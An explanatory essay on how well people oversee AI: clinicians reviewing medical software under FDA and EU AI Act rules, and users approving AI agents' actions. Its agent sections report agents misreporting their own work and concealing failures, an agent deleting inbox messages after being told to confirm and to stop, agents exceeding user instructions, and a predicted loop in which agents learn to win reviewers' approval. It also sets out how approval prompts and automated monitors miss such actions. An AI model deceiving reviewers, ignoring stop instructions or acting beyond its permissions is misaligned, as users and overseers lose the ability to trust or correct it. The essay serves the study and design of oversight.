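An update disrupts this knowledge more when it introduces more new errors. Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. When they retrained a simple model that predicts deaths in hospital, its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 40%. A neural network for the same task had a compatibility score of 76%. But they trained the old versions on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, a far bigger change than most updates to a product already in use.

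The Fibresolve update was much less disruptive. The published figures imply that the first version was correct for 222 of the 300 patients and the second for 228, and that the two disagreed on 10. The second version must have corrected eight errors and introduced two, so it kept 220 of the first version's 222 correct answers, a compatibility score of 99%. A physician who had learned the first version's weaknesses would have had little to relearn. Companies could include a minimum compatibility score among a plan's pass marks, since overall sensitivity and specificity can stay the same while the errors move to different patients. Bansal and colleagues also made retrained models more compatible by penalizing new errors during training, at first with little loss of accuracy.

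No published study seems to have measured how well clinicians caught a medical AI's errors before and after an update. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, interviews with 15 hospital clinicians suggested that earlier experience with risk scores affects whether they will adopt a new sepsis tool. Clinicians could plausibly carry expectations from one version to the next in the same way, but this doesn't show that they miss more errors as a result. The argument that stale knowledge leads clinicians to miss errors therefore rests mostly on the game and on reasoning about how people learn.

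The switch to Epic's revised sepsis model was a good opportunity to test how an update affects clinicians' review of alerts. At all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the original model sent the alerts until the new one replaced it, and the researchers could see what both would have flagged for the same patients. They compared the timing of the new model's warnings with the first signs that clinicians suspected sepsis, but did not measure whether clinicians became better or worse at telling correct alerts from false ones.

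A company's own monitoring is unlikely to fill this gap. The FDA expects companies to track a device's adverse events and performance after an update, and Congress has asked the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use. But measuring how often the software is wrong doesn't show how often its reviewers notice. In the example of the doctor and the discharged patients, monitoring the software would correctly show errors falling from 5% to 2%.

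In its guidance, the FDA asks companies whether testing a planned change on a database is enough, or whether people need to interact with the device to reveal a risk. The Fibresolve comparison used only the two versions' outputs, so it doesn't show whether physicians would recognise the second version's errors as often as the first's.

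## When regulation counts on the clinician as the safeguard

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without applying to the FDA. The exemption depends partly on whether clinicians can check the basis of a recommendation for themselves.

### Four conditions for the exemption

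The law sets four conditions, and software must meet all of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets each one:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published treatment guidelines.
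3. It supports a health care professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The woman with the headache could encounter both exempt software and software that counts as a device. A program that looks for bleeding on her CT scan fails the first condition, and an app that advises her directly fails the third because she is not a health care professional. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. The alert about fluoxetine and sumatriptan can qualify for the exemption if the physician can see what it is based on, since the FDA lists warnings about drug interactions among its examples of exempt software.

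The conditions apply less clearly to a tool that recommends a triage level. The FDA says that routine vital signs taken at a single visit generally don't count as a pattern, so the tool could pass the first condition. But the agency also says that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A triage nurse with three to five minutes per patient seems to fit that description. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

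### What the fourth condition takes for granted

The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, which data it needs and how it was developed and tested. The software should also show relevant details about the patient, including any missing data. These recommendations are sensible; for example, a nurse who can see that the software had no temperature reading can more easily question its conclusion.

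But software can meet the condition by enabling a review that the clinician may never do. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt if, among other things, it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and explains the ranking. The FDA adds that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. If the ranking draws on six studies and each report takes 20 minutes to read, a proper review takes two hours per patient. An oncologist might do that for an unusual case, but probably not for every patient in a clinic.

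In another example, software that ranks depression treatments in much the same way is a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. The company could apparently make it exempt by adding that information, even if no psychiatrist ever opened a report.

Suppose 5% of such a tool's recommendations are wrong. Out of every 1,000 recommendations, 10 wrong ones reach patients if clinicians catch 80% of the errors, and 45 do if they catch 10%. The tool and its documentation are the same in both cases, so the tool would be exempt in both. Telling the cases apart would require measuring the catch rate, which is not among the steps the FDA recommends for meeting the fourth condition.

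The evidence on drug interaction alerts gives little reason to assume the rate is high. Time and training don't guarantee a high rate either, since planted errors in the Lahore trial misled physicians who had both.

There is still a good case for the exemption. A drug interaction checker does roughly what a pharmacist's reference book does, and nobody expects the FDA to test whether pharmacists read critically. Reviewing every reminder and order set would take a lot of the agency's time and delay useful software. This argument is strongest for software that retrieves a known fact and weaker for software that weighs dozens of details about a patient, because the clinician can't confirm that kind of result by looking it up.

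### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. Law firms disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while DLA Piper (2026) describes a "notable departure" from the earlier guidance. The texts of the 2022 and 2026 guidance support each view on a different point.

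| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth only |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third condition | Discussed under the fourth |
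| Explaining the basis | Purpose, inputs, methods, testing and patient details | Largely the same, with new advice to avoid overloading the clinician |

The change for single recommendations matters most in practice. In 2022, the FDA reasoned that people are more likely to accept one answer than to choose carefully from a list, so it treated software that gave one answer as directing the clinician. Software that named one cancer drug could not qualify for the exemption, though software that ranked several treatments could. Under the new policy, software that names the only appropriate treatment is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to apply its device requirements if the software meets the other conditions.

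This removes an incentive for companies to add two unsuitable drugs to the one suitable drug their software found, just to make a list. A ranked list also offers little protection if clinicians always choose the first item.

But the new policy relies on the software being right that there is only one option. Suppose guidelines recommend a single antibiotic for an infection unless the patient is allergic to it, and the patient's allergy is missing from the record. The software shows only that drug. The physician can catch the error by asking about allergies, but nothing on the screen prompts the question. The advice to display missing data helps only if the software doesn't treat "no allergy recorded" as "no allergy".

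The revision changed the FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions more than the result. In 2022, the third and fourth conditions each had a time limit, and each gave the agency a ground for treating software for urgent decisions as a device. Under the fourth, the FDA wrote that clinicians were unlikely to have time to review the basis for urgent recommendations. The revision removed the limit from the third condition and kept the one in the fourth. Covington is right that the overall approach stayed the same, but it describes the limit as moving from the third condition to the fourth, which already had one.

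The January 6 version caused some confusion because it still contained a sentence applying the time limit to the third condition. The National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight. It evidently was, since the history in the January 29 version records a minor correction that deleted the reference.

The revision also partly addresses an older legal objection from the law firm King & Spalding. *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the FDA had added requirements to the third condition that are not in the law, including the limits on single recommendations and urgent decisions. The limit on urgent decisions fits better under the fourth condition, which requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, because a clinician needs time to do that.

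By the same logic, tiredness, heavy workloads and long experience with an accurate tool should also matter, since each may make people worse at checking. The FDA singles out time pressure, which is easier to judge from a product's intended use. A company knows whether it is selling a stroke alarm, but it can't know how many alerts a physician will already have seen that day.

### Radiology triage software

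One kind of radiology triage software depends less on the clinician to catch its errors. It analyses each scan as it arrives and, if it finds signs of an emergency, alerts a specialist or moves the scan up the reading queue. It does not meet the first condition for the exemption because it analyses images. In 2018 the FDA placed this type of software in class II, the middle of its three risk categories, and later added it to its regulations as section 892.2080 (FDA, 2020).

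According to the FDA's entry, these products give no information from the image analysis beyond the triage and notification. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan learns that the software marked it as urgent, but gets no diagnosis to agree with.

Suppose the woman's CT scan joins a queue of 20 and the radiologist takes six minutes over each. Without the software, her scan waits two hours. If the software flags it, the radiologist reads it next. If the software misses the bleed, her scan keeps its place, and three wrongly flagged scans moving ahead of it would add 18 minutes. A miss therefore delays the reading, but the radiologist still reads the scan as long as the software only changes the order. When a sepsis model misses a patient, by contrast, no alert prompts anyone to check on them.

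The arrangement has weaknesses. An extra 18 minutes can matter to someone with a bleed, and a radiologist who knows that the software checks every scan may read the unflagged ones less carefully, which would be a form of automation bias. The safeguard is strongest if radiologists read scans at the bottom of the queue as thoroughly as those at the top.

FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* gives the text of the regulation. Companies must test how accurate the algorithm is and how effective the triage is, for example by measuring whether clinicians review prioritised images sooner. They must also report how results vary with factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Measuring time to review is a more demanding test than testing the algorithm alone because it captures an effect on people's work, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists then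 read the scans correctly.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

Both the exemption and the radiology rule predate most medical uses of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

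Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a framework that sorts each function of a device along two axes. The first is how strongly the function directs the user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself. The second is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be. Risk generally rises along both axes.

For the woman with the headache, a program that drafts a leaflet about migraines would be low on both axes. One that lists possible causes for the physician to consider would be higher on the second, because omitting a diagnosis could be fatal. A program that assigned her level 3 and put her in the queue without asking a nurse would be high on both. A program that automatically booked a routine follow-up appointment would be high on the first axis but low on the second.

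The first axis treats advice as safer than action, presumably because a person can intervene. The difference in safety depends on how often that person catches errors. If the clinician catches only one error in ten, an advisory system is nearly as risky as an autonomous one, and it could be riskier if the clinician also overrules correct advice. A company could move its product toward the lower-risk end of this axis by adding a confirmation button, so the FDA would need evidence of what people do before they press it.

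AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the FDA is also considering an assessment of competency before a device goes on sale, which would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation. Medical schools similarly examine students on set questions and then observe them with patients. This approach suits a chatbot, which can answer far more kinds of question than a company could list in advance. The clinical part could also show how well clinicians catch the device's errors, but only if the study records their decisions as well as the device's answers.

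Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model built by another company. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper's 26 questions cover master files for such models, which let a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information that device makers can refer to in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

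That division of responsibility is reasonable, but it becomes harder to maintain when the model changes. If the supplier replaces the model with a more accurate version, the errors may affect different patients even though the device maker has changed nothing. A predetermined change control plan could cover the switch if the device maker knows about it in time to run the planned tests. Clinicians would also need to know about the switch.

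The paper also includes questions about AI agents, whose steps may belong at different points on the two axes. Looking up a patient's last blood test has mild consequences, but changing a prescription based on the result may have serious ones. A company that classified the agent by its average step would understate the risk of the worst one.

### The European duty to enable oversight

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software can be a reason not to regulate it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that supply a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely.

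Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system. The Lahore trial suggests that awareness alone is a weak remedy.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the Act divides responsibility for preventing automation bias between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the system. They argue that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context in which people use it, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how much time a nurse has for each patient. If patients come to harm, an inspector can easily confirm that the warning exists, but not that the nurse was aware of the bias at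 the time.

The Act requires more for one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 14 has no equivalent requirement for triage recommendations.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe two ways a triage system can be high-risk under the Act. A system that is a medical device and needs approval from an independent body is high-risk under the part of the Act that covers regulated products. Other emergency triage systems are high-risk because Annex III lists them. The draft's examples include software that prioritises emergency department patients without making a clinical assessment.

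These systems are still high-risk when a human makes the final decision. In another of the draft's examples of a high-risk system, software ranks waiting emergency calls and alerts a call-taker to the life-threatening ones, but the call-taker decides whom to answer first.

The route by which a system is classed as high-risk affects when its oversight duties begin. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the dates as December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. The National Law Review explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the requirements, which had been due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. A triage tool that makes clinical assessments, and so is more likely to be a medical device, may have eight months longer to comply than one that only sorts a queue.

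The requirements for medical devices may change again before then. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer who specialises in AI, explained in an interview for *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) that the amendment lets the Commission drop requirements that duplicate existing device rules. A separate proposal from December 2025 would handle AI requirements within ordinary device approval. Lölfing advises companies to document human oversight in their device applications now.

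Some EU exemptions also depend on a person reviewing the material. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides whether someone gets healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt from the high-risk rules because it performs a narrow task and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But an office buys such software mainly to save its staff from reading long reports. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and the official reads only the summary, the exemption has removed the oversight duties from a case that needed them.

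### When a signature stands in for a review

The Commission recognises that human oversight can be a formality. In one of its draft examples, humans formally oversee a ride-hailing company's pay algorithm, but in practice the algorithm alone determines drivers' pay, and appeals rarely change the result. The Commission treats the system as high-risk despite the formal oversight.

The best-known medical example comes from Cigna, a large American health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's physicians had signed off on denials of payment in batches without opening the patients' files. Software had set aside claims for tests and treatments that weren't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. State rules generally expected a physician to review such denials, and each one carried a physician's name.

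Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures, and that it didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That timing matters medically, but a patient could still receive an unexpected bill. Patients sued the company in California later that year. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's individual circumstances.

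The strength of a law like this depends on what evidence regulators can demand. A signature proves that someone approved the decision, but a log of which records the physician opened, and for how long, can show that the physician couldn't have reviewed the case. For example, a physician who signs 3,000 denials in an eight-hour day has less than ten seconds for each, which isn't enough to read a medical file. Spending longer doesn't prove that the physician thought about the case, so an inspector would also need to reread a sample of the files to check whether the denials were right.

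Article 14 might protect European patients less than its wording suggests. The AI Act treats software that sets prices or assesses risk for health insurance as high-risk, but the Commission's draft guidelines place software for managing claims outside that category. A private insurer in Europe could therefore probably use software like Cigna's without having to meet the Act's oversight duties. If a public authority used similar software to decide who is entitled to healthcare, the system would normally be high-risk and the duties would apply.

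## What changes when the system under review is an agent

A person who approves an agent's requests all day can end up with a long record of decisions they barely reviewed, like a physician who signs 3,000 denials. Both reviewers are human, so much of what hospitals have learned about attention and deference should also apply to people who review agents. But the work differs, so agents are harder to review in some ways and easier in others.

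| | Nurse reviewing a triage recommendation | Person reviewing an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | One level for one patient | One step in a chain of actions |
| Evidence | The patient | Files, logs and often the agent's own account |
| Time | Minutes | Often seconds per request |
| Fixing a mistake | The nurse can change the level while the patient waits | Easy for an edited file, impossible for a sent email |
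| Cost of a pause | The patient may get worse | Usually just delayed work |
| Checking the reviewer | Past charts and written cases | Full logs, repeated tests and planted errors |

### Harmless steps in a forbidden chain

Whether an agent's action is acceptable can depend on what it did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this auditor and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who sees only the request cannot tell that sending the file would break the user's rule.

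They tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
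| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The first two columns of figures are the catch rate and the false override rate. Extra information helped here, although adding test results to potassium warnings did not make physicians act on more of the dangerous ones. A likely reason is that the short description left out the evidence of a violation. The last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, and it disappeared for violations that depended on several linked steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

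More information also made people refuse more safe requests. If all mistakes counted equally, review would break even when 15.6% of requests were unsafe, with either the short description or the full log. But a wrong refusal usually does less harm with an agent than with a patient, because the agent can try something else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A second AI system reviewed the 720 that went beyond Codex's basic permissions, and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three.

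### When the agent describes its own work

A nurse who doubts a recommendation can examine the patient and may find a symptom missing from the software's output, such as a stiff neck. Someone reviewing an agent may have only the agent's summary of what it did. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that conceal failures and reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions.

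Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that such accounts can also mislead software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check on its coding agent, Claude Code. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool results, the check did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. The sample is small and the reviewer was a program, but the result resembles the dermatology study, in which plain-language explanations made members of the public more likely to follow a wrong prediction.

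A person reviewing an agent's work can open the changed file or check the bank balance, which is the nearest equivalent to a clinician examining the patient. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure how agents used data or made decisions in the background.

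Approval prompts often don't help with this because they show commands rather than effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. For example, a one-line request to run a script doesn't show what the script will do.

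### Undoing, pausing and repeating

Some agent actions can't be undone, whereas triage levels are easy to revise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible (emailing a customer, for example) and that 73% of all actions involve a human in some way. Both estimates rely on Claude's own classification of about a million actions that customers' agents took using Claude. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version of a file, so irreversible actions may be more common in other fields.

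Even when an agent's mistake is reversible, the reviewer has to stop the agent before it makes the same mistake again. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Pausing an agent is usually safer than making a patient wait. If an agent waits an hour for permission to change a spreadsheet, the user gets the spreadsheet an hour later, but an hour's delay could be fatal to a patient with a brain bleed. An agent that repairs a telephone network during an outage is one exception.

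Agents are also easier to study. A developer can restore a copy of the files and run the same tests again, whereas a patient's arrival at the emergency department can't be repeated. A company can also give an old request to a second reviewer who has plenty of time to consider it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing what careful reviewers find with what people catch under a normal workload. Companies can thus measure catch rates without waiting for harm, which hospitals find difficult.

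### Approval fatigue and a 97% approval rate

Approval fatigue is closely related to alert fatigue. In both, inattentive people press the button that lets work continue, whether that means dismissing an alert or granting an agent's request. The same habit therefore produces a high override rate in a hospital but a high approval rate with an agent.

An approval rate for an agent's actions, like an override rate for warnings, doesn't show whether people can tell good ones from bad. A physician who dismisses a good warning through inattention has at least chosen the order that goes through, but an inattentive user may approve a bad action that no human has thought about.

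Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had given earlier. The company says this suggests many users click without reading, though a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests, since most are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it saw, yet it refused 90% of test cases in which Trębacz and colleagues had made an agent overstep its instructions. The 3% of requests that Claude Code's users refused could include every unsafe request if 1% of all requests were unsafe, but at most three in five of them if 5% were.

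Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they thought of something they like better, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisably dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

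Fatigue could explain that decline, or testers could have learned to disregard the prompts if nearly all the earlier ones had been harmless. But neither explains most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Even if a company kept its reviewers as fresh as they were at the start, they would still be a poor safeguard.

Real users may do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for less manual approval. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative screen. But judging requests was their whole task, and half the requests were unsafe. Dangerous requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so the testers' lower figure may be closer to how often people refuse them when approval interrupts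 other work.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people read them more closely. In Yan's study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the out-of-scope ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but about 60% of the out-of-scope actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of those 148. The two groups' tasks differed in other ways, and some participants may have welcomed the extra actions, but 18 prompts are too few for tiredness to be a convincing explanation.

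Hospitals generally decide which alerts their physicians see, while many users of agents can turn off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

Users who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In its February study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for very experienced users. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that they were paying attention. We can't tell how many errors they missed.

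### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start with the demands on the user, who has to follow the agent's plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what each step might cause, while trying to do their own work.

The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Similarly, a developer who no longer writes much code may understand the program less well and have more trouble spotting errors in it.

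Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers can treat human approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If training rewards agents for those approvals, later agents will produce more such summaries, and reviewers will examine them even less.

The experiments on approval prompts support the first step well. The second has less evidence, much of it from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own reports that they struggle to stay engaged. The colonoscopy study is relevant, but a heavier workload could explain its result. The feedback loop is a prediction, though a plausible one. An agent trained on approvals could learn to produce whatever reviewers accept, including the errors they fail to notice, much as Epic's original sepsis model learned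 from the cases that clinicians had recognised.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, so they seem to be adapting.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools can help with this problem, but point out that people still need to pay attention to use them. The experiment with four approval screens supports both points. The best screen greatly improved the catch rate, but volunteers still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests.

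They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will soon make oversight unnecessary. Training on people's preferences can't reliably correct an agent if those people are too tired or deferential to notice its mistakes. This argument applies most strongly to training that relies only on users' approvals. A developer who also runs independent tests on the agent's work gets feedback that doesn't depend on how alert the user was.

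### Fifty-four seconds or nine minutes

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus says that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. In responses to a US government consultation that the report cites, Perplexity and Anthropic each identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human. The report also cites Anthropic's finding that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to do less of it. These companies benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions, but they also have the best data on how customers respond to interruptions.

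Reviewing every action becomes difficult when an agent takes hundreds a day. A reviewer with six hours a day would have 54 seconds for each of 400 actions. The company could instead escalate selected actions to the reviewer and let the rest proceed. Escalating 10% would give the reviewer nine minutes for each of 40 actions, but the reviewer would see none of the errors in the other 90%.

Whether escalation works better than reviewing everything depends on how well the software chooses which actions to escalate. Suppose eight of the day's 400 actions are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30% of errors when spending 54 seconds on each action but 80% when spending nine minutes. Reviewing everything catches 2.4 errors on average. Forty actions escalated at random would contain 0.8 errors on average, and the reviewer would catch about 0.6. If the software includes six of the eight errors among the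 40, the reviewer catches 4.8 on average. Escalation catches more errors than reviewing everything only if the 40 actions include more than three of the eight errors.

Those catch rates are invented. The volunteers who saw a full log took less than 54 seconds per request and caught about two thirds of the unsafe ones, but they made 12 decisions, not 400. If 0.8% of this agent's actions were irreversible, there would be about three a day, and the reviewer could easily examine all of them, provided the software could recognise them first.

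### A reviewer with limited capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens as software escalates more actions to a reviewer who gets tired. The software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those at or above a threshold. A dangerous action can get through because its score is below the threshold or because the reviewer misses it. Lowering the threshold means fewer dangerous actions skip review, but the extra work can tire the reviewer and lead them to miss more.

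In the model, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. After ℓ reviews, the chance is:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, a dangerous action that comes up as the 30th review has a 90% chance of being caught. If the software escalates 20 more harmless actions first, the dangerous one becomes the 50th review and the chance falls to 50%. The extra reviews have no safety benefit and use up attention needed for the dangerous action.

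Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan deliberately chose difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as needing approval or blocking, so companies shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target. In ordinary work, where most actions are harmless, the safest rate would probably be much lower if the software could identify the dangerous ones.

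The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could see the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones to the end of the queue would not make the earlier reviews worse, and escalating more actions would never lower safety in this model. But an agent usually asks for approval when it reaches a step, so the reviewer can't see the riskiest requests first. The model also leaves out breaks, which might restore some of the reviewer's attention.

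The risk scores came from fixed rules and a real AI model, but the reviewer's fatigue was assumed. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that more escalation can reduce safety follows from that assumption, not from observations of real people. The results do show how large the effect could be if attention declined in this way, and that the safest escalation rate changes with the reviewer's capacity.

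The limited evidence from people suggests the same trend. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, though they caught only about 17% at the start, far below the 100% in the model. The New York clinicians who received more reminders per visit also accepted a smaller share of them, though the extra reminders may not have been the cause. To test the model properly, researchers would need to randomly assign reviewers different workloads and plant the same errors in each.

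Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an error. Turan's labels are one person's judgement. When an AI model labelled the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, it labelled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. People might disagree more or less than that, but any measured catch rate will depend partly on whose standard the researchers use.

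### One reviewer for many agents

If the company in the earlier example runs five such agents, the agents take 2,000 actions a day, and a single reviewer has less than 11 seconds for each. To keep nine minutes per review, the company could escalate only 2% of actions, and the reviewer would not see the rest.

The reviewer's load can grow faster than the number of agents, because agents that work together also send one another instructions and results. Five agents have 10 possible pairs, and ten agents have 45. Not every pair will communicate, but a reviewer may have to follow a decision through several agents to understand it. Reid and colleagues point out that there may be no single log containing the whole chain of reasoning. In the invoice example, one agent might prepare the file and another send it, so the second agent's log would not show where the data came from. Full logs are much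 less of an advantage if the reviewer has to piece them together under time pressure.

Agents built from the same specification can also share a flaw. A reviewer who notices it may be able to fix every copy with one correction. But if the reviewer approves a faulty request the first time, other agents may send the same request, and it may begin to look routine.

Managers can see when an emergency department has too many patients because the waiting room is full. But a reviewer with too many agents can clear the queue by approving requests faster, which may hide the overload. Reid and colleagues warn that hidden overload can last a long time before any particular failure gets through.

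## Review arrangements that catch more errors

Asking overloaded reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to work for long, because of tiredness and deference. A company can also change how the review is arranged. Small changes include showing fewer alerts, marking the doubtful ones or asking for the clinician's own answer first. Hospitals, researchers and one US state have tried larger changes to who does the work first, who checks it and how long the checking continues.

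### A second model that hides doubtful predictions

Suppose the triage software is about to recommend level 3 for the woman with the headache, but a second model identifies her as the kind of patient the software often gets wrong. The second model hides the recommendation, so the nurse grades her unaided and can't defer to the software if it is wrong.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested an "auditor" model on past records from hospitals in Nashville and Boston. An AI model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or soon need intensive care, and at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. The auditor picked out predictions that were probably wrong or very uncertain, and the system withheld them.

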